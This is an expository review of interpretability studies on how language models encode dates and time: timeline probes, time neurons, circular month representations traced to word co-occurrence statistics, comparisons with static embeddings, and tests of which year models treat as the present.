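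With three such pairs, a Voyage AI model ordered US presidents' State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 with a Kendall's τ of 0.79, which means that about 90% of all pairs of speeches were in the right order. OpenAI's ada-002 scored 0.59, or about 80% of pairs. Daily news from 2020 to 2025 also fell roughly into order between the dates that defined the axis, but the ordering became unreliable beyond them. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects gradual changes in news topics during a particular period, and they see no sign of a general scale of time. Their study doesn't compare models by size, and it uses the models' final output, so it can't show what Llama-2's middle layers contain. But a local ordering of this kind would also do well on Gurnee and Tegmark's missing centuries.

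If a model places different kinds of things on a shared timeline, a probe trained on some kinds should also work on others. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without one type of item, such as books, and then tested them on it. For historical figures, leaving out one occupation made almost no difference. For entertainment, the 70-billion-parameter model's error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, and its lead over the 7-billion-parameter model shrank by about half. The probes still put the missing items in mostly the right order, so Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the errors to a constant shift, which arose because books, films and songs in the list have different typical dates and the probe had learned the wrong average. Part of the larger model's advantage on this list seems to depend on training the probe on the right type of work.

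### Does the model use its timeline?

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama-2 itself uses this information by searching for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of entertainment, although nobody had trained it to track dates. They used this neuron to change the decade in the model's completions.

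They also set individual neurons to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten passages where each change most worsened the model's next-token prediction. For another time neuron, seven of the ten passages mentioned a date between 1991 and 1993. The token that became harder to predict was part of a title in nine cases, usually of an album or a song, and was never part of a date. After "was released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album", the probability of the correct next token fell to about a tenth of its earlier value. The model may use the date to pick the right album, or the neuron may respond to the pop music of those years more generally. For the neuron with the 0.77 correlation, two of the ten affected tokens were digits of a year. The term "time neurons" is probably too narrow for what these neurons do.

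Modell intervened on the timeline as a whole. For 1,400 songs, films and books, he took the last token of the title and added a vector pointing to a chosen year on his curve, then checked whether the model's completion fell within two years of that year. This shifted the model's answers towards the target years, and the model almost always still completed the sentence with a year, except when he steered towards the 1950s. This is better evidence that the model uses its timeline than results from a single neuron, though it comes from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

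The effect also varied by layer, peaking at layers 8 and 14, dropping sharply after layer 15 and disappearing by layer 20 of 32. Probes can still read the date from those later layers about as well as from the middle ones. By then, attention has probably copied the date to later tokens, so changing the original has no effect. A probe's score in the last third of the network therefore measures information that is still present but that the model may no longer use.

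### Newer models and the shape of time

*Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks at a different kind of historical time, the era in which a text was written. The researchers asked models to write as if they lived in the Old, Middle or Early Modern period of English or Chinese. They then subtracted the average activation for modern writing to get a vector for each period. In a plot of Qwen2.5-14B's activations, the periods followed each other along a smooth curve in both languages. When the researchers added the Early Modern English vector to the activations, the model answered a question about the good life in the style of Shakespeare's time.

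They interpret this as a continuous timeline that the two languages share. But they had only four periods, and a smooth curve can fit any four points. Their comparison of steering methods also gave mixed results. They measured the share of people and things in the output that came from after the target period. Steering along a fitted curve instead of using a separate vector for each period cut this share slightly in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.338 to 0.324, but raised it in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.187 to 0.316. Style and date were also hard to separate. For the Old period, removing the main directions for archaic style let more later knowledge into the output. The four models ranged from 8 to 14 billion parameters and mostly came from different families, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of size.

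Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, did include a range of sizes, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, in the Llama 3 family. They gave models short stories about three people, such as one in which "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope", followed by a question like who is oldest. They then tested which geometric shape best described the activations. For each candidate shape, they worked out the ideal distance dᵢⱼ between every two dates. On a circle, for example, 31 December is next to 1 January. They fitted a linear projection W to reproduce these distances and measured the error on held-out activations x:

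S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

The table shows the best shape for the five main tasks, which was the same at all three model sizes. Fit is −log S, so higher is better, and accuracy is the share of questions the model answered correctly.

| Task | Best shape | Fit: 3B, 8B, 70B | Accuracy: 3B, 8B, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the year | circle | 2.50, 2.48, 2.91 | 81%, 39%, 93% |
| Time of day | circle | 1.28, 1.30, 1.48 | 30%, 12%, 53% |
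| Duration | logarithmic line | 3.12, 2.99, 3.19 | 30%, 9%, 62% |
| How often something happens | logarithmic line | 3.73, 3.88, 3.86 | 46%, 28%, 60% |
| Year of a notable event | semicircle | 2.19, 2.27, 2.64 | 49%, 31%, 18% |

On a logarithmic line, the step from a day to a week takes up about as much room as the step from a month to a few months. Tiblias and colleagues warn that the logarithmic spacing may be an artefact, because the intervals they chose were already spaced this way. They also tested three variants of the questions, such as which person was born in summer. The best-fitting shape was again the same at every model size for two variants, but for the third, about cold and warm months, it changed from separate clusters to a curve in the 70-billion-parameter model.

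The shapes were already in place at 3 billion parameters, so in this range they aren't emergent in the strong sense. The largest model had the best fit on four of the five main tasks, but the 8-billion model didn't consistently do better than the 3-billion one. The models also differed in ways besides size. The 3-billion model belongs to a later release, Llama 3.2, and the researchers ran the two larger models with their weights rounded to 4 bits to save computing power.

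To test whether the 3-billion model used these shapes, they added noise to just two dimensions that carried the date. This lowered the model's accuracy, while the same noise in small random sets of dimensions had no detectable effect. Across the three Llama models, a better fit tended to go with better answers (a rank correlation of 0.51). The years of notable events were a clear exception. The 70-billion model had the best-fitting timeline of the three models for these events but gave the fewest correct answers, 18%, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three names at random.

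## How much of a model's timeline comes from word statistics?

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, based only on how often other words occur near it. These vectors form circles for the days of the year and curves for historical events, like those that Tiblias and colleagues fitted to Llama 3. If word embeddings put the months in a ring and the years in order, the dates that a probe decodes from a language model may come from the same word counts.

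### Why months form a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, arranges the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order, each set around its own circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such shapes to a regularity in text. How often two months are mentioned near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, and hardly at all on which months they are.

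They start from a table with one entry for every pair of words. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur within 16 words of each other (closer pairs count for more), the entry is

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The entry is zero for two words that appear together as often as expected by chance, and about 0.67 for two that appear together twice as often. Popular methods for making static embeddings, such as word2vec, in effect compress this table. They find its strongest patterns, called eigenvectors, and give each word one coordinate per pattern. That coordinate is the word's value in the pattern times the square root of the pattern's strength, or eigenvalue.

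Suppose the table contained only the four seasons, with these entries:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A pattern is an eigenvector of the table if multiplying it by the table only rescales it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. One example is the pattern that gives winter +1, summer −1 and the other two seasons 0. The winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the summer row gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Spring and autumn are each as similar to winter as to summer, so their rows give 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.8, so the eigenvalue is 0.8. The matching pattern for spring and autumn has the same eigenvalue. A third pattern, with +1 for winter and summer and −1 for spring and autumn, has an eigenvalue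 of 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. The remaining eigenvector gives all four seasons the same value, and subtracting the average vector removes it.

To get coordinates, we first scale each pattern to length 1, which turns ±1 into ±0.71 in the first two patterns. Multiplying by √0.8 gives ±0.63. The first two coordinates are (0.63, 0) for winter, (0, 0.63) for spring, (−0.63, 0) for summer and (0, −0.63) for autumn. These four points lie on a circle in calendar order, and the two coordinates account for 1.6/1.8 = 89% of the variance. The third coordinate raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues find this saddle in the vectors for the months too.

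The same thing happens on any ring of evenly spaced words whose co-occurrence depends only on the distance between them. The patterns are always sines and cosines. If x is a word's position on the ring, running from −1 to 1, its coordinates are proportional to

a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

In Wikipedia, the association between two months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. This makes aₙ² proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where a larger σ means a slower fall, so faster waves get smaller coordinates. With σ = 1, the pair of waves that completes two cycles a year has 27% of the variance of the pair that completes one, so a plot of the two largest components shows a circle.

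Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle both in static embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. "May" was out of place among the static embeddings because it is also a common verb. In Gemma 2, this distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that May is a month. So the language model uses context to distinguish between the word's meanings, which a static embedding can't do.

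### Why years form a curve

Years don't wrap around, so the earliest and latest centuries in a range aren't neighbours. Suppose that each of three successive centuries has an association of 1 with itself and 0.5 with a neighbouring century, and that the earliest and latest have an association of 0.2 with each other. The squared distance between two centuries' vectors is the sum of their associations with themselves minus twice their association with each other. For neighbouring centuries this is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so they are 1 apart. For the earliest and latest it is 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6, so they are about 1.26 apart. On a straight line the two ends would be 2 apart, so the middle century must lie off the line between them.

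A longer run of years bends for the same reason. The association between years falls quickly at first as the gap between them grows, then levels off, so distant years are closer together than they would be on a straight line. The largest component rises roughly from the earliest years to the latest, and the next is high in the middle and low at both ends, or the reverse. Plotted against each other, these two form an open arch. Smaller components oscillate faster and add ripples to the arch. This fits Modell's finding that a probe could read several smooth functions of the year from Llama-2-7B, besides the year itself.

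The static vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrence no longer depends only on distance in time. Gemma 2 also departs from the theory because it splits years into digits, which makes its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 more alike than their dates would suggest.

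A linear probe can read the years well even though they lie on a wavy curve, because it can add the waves together, and enough sines and cosines in the right proportions approximate a straight line. On a ring, the slowest wave alone recovers position with an R² of 0.61, and the five slowest together reach 0.89. In general, the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of components the probe can use. Karkada and colleagues checked this on the years 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 of them and testing on another 60. The training error fell at the predicted rate. With 60 components, the probes could match every training year exactly, but their errors on the other years rose sharply. The theory also explains why Gurnee and Tegmark needed only a few principal components to recover dates. The slowest waves are both the largest components and the most useful for reading the year.

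### Deleting every link between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months, such as "the shop is closed from January to March". They set the table entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months co-occurred only as often as chance predicts. This imitates deleting every sentence that mentions two months. Embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still placed the months in a circle in the right order, and the similarities between them were close to the values that had been removed.

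The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" and "January", and "beach" more often with "August". Two months that never share a sentence still get similar vectors if they occur with the same seasonal words. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words. The deletion changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries of the table, so it barely affects these eigenvalues when the vocabulary is large. In a table of 22 words, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it, since they aren't seasonal.

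The embedding also has to have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. If each vector had 25,000 numbers, one for each word, the vectors would in theory reproduce the altered table exactly, including its zeros, and there would be no circle. A smaller embedding has to keep the patterns that many words share and drop the details of particular pairs.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a small neural network in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They gave it lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, but not their order or how often they appeared, and trained it to compress each list into a vector of 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it. The months again formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed in much the same direction as "December". In superposition, such overlaps usually cause errors, but they help when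 two words tend to occur together, because a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas".

These experiments show that word counts are enough to produce the shapes. They don't show that a language model's circle comes only from word counts, although the close match in Gemma 2 makes that a reasonable first guess. Even if it does, the circle could still have something to do with time. "Ski" and "December" go together because of the actual seasons, so a compressed record of word use contains some information about the calendar.

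### What a language model does with its circles

A model can have a circle and still be unable to reason about dates. Engels and colleagues gave models 49 problems such as working out which day is two days from Monday, and 144 similar problems about months. GPT-2 has both circles, but it solved only 8 of the day problems and 10 of the month problems, about what guessing would give (7 and 12). Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. Over this range, the ability to do calendar arithmetic may be emergent in the strong sense, but the circle isn't. The newer models also trained on far more text, so their size may not be the reason they did better.

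In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues then moved the activation at the name of the day or month to another point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, especially for days of the week. The circle therefore carries the information about which day or month the question mentions.

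*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months using ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at layer 18, where the researchers found no circle for the answer; that circle appears only in layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from month questions into sums produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. In many cases where the model named the wrong month, it had still computed the correct sum.

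The model uses the circle to identify the month and a general-purpose code for numbers to do the calculation. This is consistent with the earlier intervention, which took place at the name of the month, before the addition, but it limits what one can infer from the shape of a representation.

Engels and colleagues noticed that Mistral 7B places "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle of days were continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.

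Gupta and colleagues also gave the model sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation at "Wednesday" halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not along the circle. In ordinary web text, too, the days formed seven clusters once the researchers had subtracted the effect of the surrounding words. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. This is consistent with an account based on word counts, which gives each day's name a position but defines none in between. The result may not apply to years or other quantities with many more values.

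### Static vectors against Llama-2

The shapes concern words that name a time, such as "March" or "1850". Predicting a historical figure's dates, as Gurnee and Tegmark's probes do, is harder because the person's name usually contains no date. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz reran their tests on world places and historical figures with static embeddings in place of Llama-2's activations. He used the same place and person names, the same split into training and test sets, and the same type of probe.

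In the simplest version, he averaged the vectors of the words in each name, so "Isaac Newton" became the midpoint of "Isaac" and "Newton". Across three published sets of word vectors, this gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Word use seems to contain a surprising number of clues. For example, the vectors of places further east are more similar to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors of places further west are more similar to those of American university names.

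Such an average is the same for two people with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one vector for each Wikipedia article from the words around links to it and from the articles it links with. These vectors are also static, but each belongs to one identified person or place. He compared the methods on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have such a vector. The pairs of R² values are for latitude and longitude.

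| Source of the vectors | Places: R² | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector of the article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
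| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the difference between the article vectors and Llama-2-7B is too small to tell which is better, but the article vectors do better than Pythia-2.8B. For places, Llama-2 is clearly more accurate than the article vectors, and half of its predictions fall within 758 kilometres of the correct location. All of these scores are somewhat inflated, because people and places with an article vector are easier for every method, including the language models.

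The language models and the static vectors also seem to hold much of the same information. Barenholtz predicted each activation from the name's static word vectors, subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. This removed at most a third of the variation in the activations, but Llama-2's R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to about 0.3. Removing the same amount of variation along random directions made almost no difference.

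Llama-2's remaining advantage over simple word averages arises inside the network, as it combines a name's tokens and retrieves what it has learned about the person. Averaging the vectors that Llama-2 assigns to those tokens before any processing gives an R² of 0.52 for year of death, about the same as the static embeddings. Processing by the network raises the R² to 0.78.

### Centuries or a blurred timeline?

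Barenholtz argues that Llama-2's advantage on dates comes mostly from sorting people into the right century. The century of a person's death accounts for 99.6% of the variance in this list. He found that no method in the main comparison ordered people well within centuries. The correlation between predicted and actual years was 0.05 for word averages, 0.10 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.12 for Llama-2-7B. He suggests that a model with a real timeline should order people within a century more accurately.

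But the correlation within centuries would be low even if Llama-2 had a continuous timeline, because its predictions are so imprecise. In the main comparison, which includes people without an article vector, its median error was 95 years, compared with 133 for Pythia and 175 for GloVe. Differences within centuries make up only 0.4% of the variance, while Llama-2's errors amount to 22%. If those errors had nothing to do with where one century ends and the next begins, the correlation within centuries would be about

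√(0.4 / (0.4 + 22)) = 0.13

which is almost exactly what Barenholtz measured. A code that distinguished only the centuries would give zero. So the low correlation shows that the timeline is blurred, but it isn't evidence that the timeline consists of separate centuries.

Another of his tests has the same weakness. When he removed everything in the activations that century labels could predict, the probes' R² fell to almost zero. This would also happen if the model had a continuous timeline, because nearly all the variation in the dates is between centuries. The remaining activations still ordered people weakly within their centuries, with a correlation of 0.13 for Llama-2. When he then removed what these activations shared with static word vectors, the correlation fell to 0.03. This is better evidence for his view, because it suggests that even Llama-2's weak ordering within centuries draws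 on information also available from word counts.

Barenholtz also left whole periods out of the training data. He divided the figures into five groups of equal size by year of death and predicted each group with a probe trained on the other four. The table gives the median errors in years.

| Period left out | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC–1150 | 644 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151–1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
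| 1386–1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600–1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815–2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 |
| None (random split) | 174 | 139 | 101 |

Over all five groups, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia. It was negative for the static vectors (−0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the article vectors), which means they did worse than guessing the average year. Barenholtz concludes from this that none of the methods generalizes well.

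Llama-2's low overall score comes mainly from the earliest and latest periods, where the probe has to extrapolate. For the three middle periods, its errors were 97 to 133 years, close to its error on a random split. If the years lie on a curve, as in Karkada and colleagues' theory, a linear formula fitted to one stretch may not stay accurate beyond it, so we would also expect a curved timeline to produce large errors at the ends. Llama-2 did better than the static vectors on unseen periods, which suggests that its dates are more than a copy of the dates in those vectors, although a good local ordering could explain its success on the middle periods.

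### How much the baseline settles

Barenholtz cautions that the article vectors start with a large advantage, because someone has already matched each one to the right person or place. Llama-2 has to work this out from the name alone. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied much of the data for the test lists. They show that word associations are enough to recover dates once one knows who the person is, but they don't do everything Llama-2 does.

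The models also locate places more accurately than the article vectors do. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the article vectors' error, and it is better at ordering places from south to north within a country (a correlation of 0.36 against 0.25). Its map is still far from reliable. When Barenholtz trained probes without one continent and tested them on it, every method did worse than guessing the average position.

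Comparing probes can't show what a model uses, so it doesn't weaken Modell's evidence that Llama-2-7B uses its timeline. That evidence doesn't undermine Barenholtz's main point either, because a model could derive its dates from word associations and then use those dates to answer questions.

Averages of word vectors probably understate what word associations can do. They ignore word order and give each word a single meaning, and the published vectors were trained on much less text than Llama-2. Barenholtz therefore treats their scores as a minimum. He concludes that accurate decoding, even on names left out of the probe's training, can't by itself distinguish a model of the world from a rich record of which words go together.

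### What larger models could add

If a language model's dates come entirely from word associations, a larger model, or one trained on more text, should still encode them more accurately, because it would learn about more people and pick up rarer associations. Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests that width also helps directly, because longer vectors have room for more of the faster waves that separate nearby years. The rise in R² from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 is therefore compatible with the word-association view. But if that view is correct, a static embedding trained on as much text should also improve, and probes on the larger model should still fail when extrapolating to a new period.

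If larger models instead form a timeline that goes beyond such associations, their lead over static vectors should widen, especially on periods left out of the probe's training. Order within centuries should also improve faster than expected from the overall error. The list of historical figures is a poor test of this. By the same formula as before, a continuous timeline would need an R² of about 0.99 to reach a correlation of 0.5 within centuries, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 0.835.

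More width might even make the shapes less visible. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. When the compressed vector had fewer than six numbers, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, the circle disappeared because each feature had its own direction, but the network could now reconstruct every feature almost perfectly. Language models are unlikely to reach that point, since they seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions. Still, if a circle did disappear in a larger network, that wouldn't mean the network had lost the information.

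Barenholtz's reanalysis doesn't show which of these things happens as models grow. He tested only Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, which differ in their training data as well as their size. He also didn't test the songs, films and books or the news headlines, where Gurnee and Tegmark found the largest gains from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Knowing the century wouldn't help date the headlines, which are all from 2010 to 2020, and would only separate songs, films and books released before 2000 from later ones. Comparing static embeddings with all three sizes of Llama-2 on both datasets would be a much better test of whether scale adds anything to a model's timeline beyond better word associations.

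## Do language models have a sense of the present?

Language models associate certain years with the present, but the year varies with the test, and there is little evidence that larger models are more accurate or consistent. A model can use the right tense for recent years and still give the wrong answer when asked what year it is. It can also accept a new date from its prompt but keep using tenses that fit the old one.

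Li, Yao and colleagues argue in *The Other Mind* (2025) that larger models judge years from a viewpoint near the present, much as people do.

### A million pairs of years

Li and colleagues asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of a million ratings per model. They then repeated the task with "number" in place of "year".

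They suspected that the ratings would follow the Weber-Fechner law from the psychology of perception. According to this law, a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so equal ratios feel like equal steps. For example, 10 and 20 seem further apart than 500 and 510. If the law also applies to distance from the present, the gap between 10 and 20 years ago should seem much larger than the gap between 400 and 410 years ago.

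To test this, they converted each rating into a distance (1 minus the similarity) and checked how well three formulas predicted it. The log-linear distance treats years as ordinary numbers:

d_log = |log i − log j|

The Levenshtein distance treats them as strings of digits, and counts how many digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one year into the other. It puts 1825 and 1925 one step apart, but 1999 and 2000 four steps apart. The reference-log-linear distance measures each year from a reference year R:

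d_ref = |log|R − i| − log|R − j|| if both years are on the same side of R

d_ref = |log|R − i| + log|R − j|| if they are on opposite sides

With R = 2025, the distance between 2015 and 2005 is log 20 − log 10 = 0.69, while the distance between 1625 and 1615 is only log 410 − log 400 = 0.02. The log-linear distance is almost the same for both pairs, at about 0.005 and 0.006.

The table gives the R² of each formula. The last two columns are for the control task with plain numbers.

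| Model | Years: log-linear | Years: Levenshtein | Years: reference | Numbers: log-linear | Numbers: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
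| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the reference distance predicts the year ratings best in most models, especially the larger ones, but it does so in only six of the 12. Its fit also doesn't rise steadily with the number of parameters. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it peaks at 14 billion parameters and is half as good at 72 billion.

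A good fit with d_ref is also weak evidence that a model compresses time logarithmically around the present. The formula adds the logarithms when two years lie on opposite sides of 2025 and subtracts them otherwise. As a result, 2020 and 2030 are 3.2 apart, slightly further than 1625 and 2005. Whether a pair straddles 2025 accounts for about 94% of the variance in d_ref across all pairs, so a model that separated past from future without any logarithmic compression would fit the formula almost perfectly. Even a model that rated years only by the number of years between them, without reference to the present, would reach an R² of about 0.69, higher than any model in the table. GPT-4o's ratings of plain numbers, for which 2025 has no special meaning, fit d_ref better than its ratings of years do.

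The comparison between the two tasks is more convincing. In all ten models whose year ratings fit any of the formulas, d_ref gained on d_log when the prompt said "year" instead of "number". In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it went from 0.22 behind to 0.09 ahead. This suggests that the models treat years differently from other numbers, and that the difference is related to where the past ends. The gain varied a lot. In the Qwen2.5 models, it was 0.01 in the smallest, 0.33 at 14 billion parameters, 0.05 at 32 billion and 0.24 at 72 billion.

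Li and colleagues set the reference year R to 2025 for every model, because they expected that fitting it would mix up the effect of time with other properties of the numbers. They also estimated the reference year without the formula, by looking for the five-year stretch in which neighbouring years were rated least similar. By the Weber-Fechner law, a model should distinguish years most sharply near its present. Only five models had a fairly clear low point: Llama 3.1 70B at 2010, Gemini 2.0 Flash at 2011, Qwen2.5 14B at 2012, Qwen2.5 72B at 2020 and GPT-4o at 2024. These years are all recent, but none is 2025, and a range from 2010 to 2024 locates the present only vaguely.

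### Neurons that prefer years

The same researchers looked for neurons that respond to years in the ten open models. They fed in each value from 1525 to 2524 twice, once after "Year:" and once after "Number:", and recorded the activity of neurons in the feed-forward blocks. A neuron qualified if it was more active after "Year:" by an average of at least two standard deviations, and if the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001, corrected for multiple tests) and had the same sign for more than 95% of the values. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of the neurons in each model qualified, mostly in the middle and later layers.

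In several models, the average activation of the 1,000 strongest of these neurons was lowest at a particular year and rose on either side of it. The dip was clearest in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Li and colleagues then fitted the neurons of each layer to a logarithmic curve,

activation = α log|2025 − year| + β

with separate fits for the past and the future. The best one was for past years in layer 71 of Qwen2.5 72B, with an R² of 0.756.

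I see nothing circular in the dip itself, because the selection compared years with numbers and ignored how activation varied from one year to the next.

This makes the dip better evidence of a special year than the ratings are. The comparison between model sizes is weaker because larger models have more layers from which to pick the best fit, and their top 1,000 neurons are a smaller share of all their neurons. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether changing these neurons changes the ratings.

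Finally, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the three distances from the residual stream while a model was rating a pair. In the two smallest Llama models, the probes mainly recovered d_log. In the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, they recovered d_ref about as well as d_log by the final layers. In the Qwen2.5 models, probe accuracy rose for d_log in the early layers and for d_ref in the middle ones. Near the end, it peaked for d_ref and dropped sharply for d_log. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models first represent a year as a number and then rebuild it as a position relative to the present.

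The last layers have a simpler explanation. The probes read the token just before the rating, so the activation there should contain the rating itself, and in five of the six Qwen2.5 models the ratings fit d_ref better than d_log. In the small Llama models, the activations contained the distance between the two years but the ratings were unrelated to it, so part of what improves with size may be the ability to use a rating scale.

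### A present made of text

Much of this structure may come from the training text. Li and colleagues measured how similar the vectors for different years were in three embedding models. The reference distance predicted these similarities with an R² of 0.52 to 0.64, about as well as it predicted the best chat models' ratings. Years in the distant past formed a dense cluster, and so did years in the distant future. The researchers suggest that future years look alike because few texts describe distinct events in them. This may also explain why the chat models rated pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past ones.

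Embedding models are also neural networks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of word counts the way a static word embedding would. Still, nobody asked these models to judge anything from the standpoint of the present. If more has been written about recent years, a model would distinguish them more finely even without any notion of "now".

### The year implied by grammar

Van Adrichem and colleagues used verb tense as a more direct test. After "In 1960 there", an English sentence usually continues with "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", it needs "will" or another present or future form. For each year, they compared the total probability the model gave to "was" and "were" with the total for "is", "are" and "will". They define the model's associative current year, or tense year, as the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable.

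In 13 base models, which have had only next-token training, the tense year was on average within 0.85 years of the date at which the training data ended. An earlier method, which checks how well a model predicts versions of documents from different dates, was off by 2.71 years.

Even in the smallest models, the tense year is close to the end of the training data. Pythia's data ends in September 2020, and its tense year is 2020 at 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and 2019 at 6.9 billion. Llama 3's data ends in December 2023, and its tense year is 2022 at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. OLMo2's data ends at the same time, and its tense year is 2023 at 1 billion parameters and 2024 at 7 billion. Over this range, the tense year is not emergent in the strong sense, and more parameters don't make it more accurate.

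Simply counting tenses in the training data reproduces the effect. OLMo2 was trained in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality mix. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled both and counted how often each tense followed the exact words "In [year] there". They also counted, more loosely, how often each year and tense occurred in the same sentence. They then worked out the tense year from each count, as they had for the models.

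| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase count | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence count | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |

Within each training stage, the 1-billion-parameter model's tense year changed little between checkpoints. It shifted when the data changed, so the content of the text mattered more than the number of training steps. A model could choose the right tense by learning which tense goes with which year, without representing the present.

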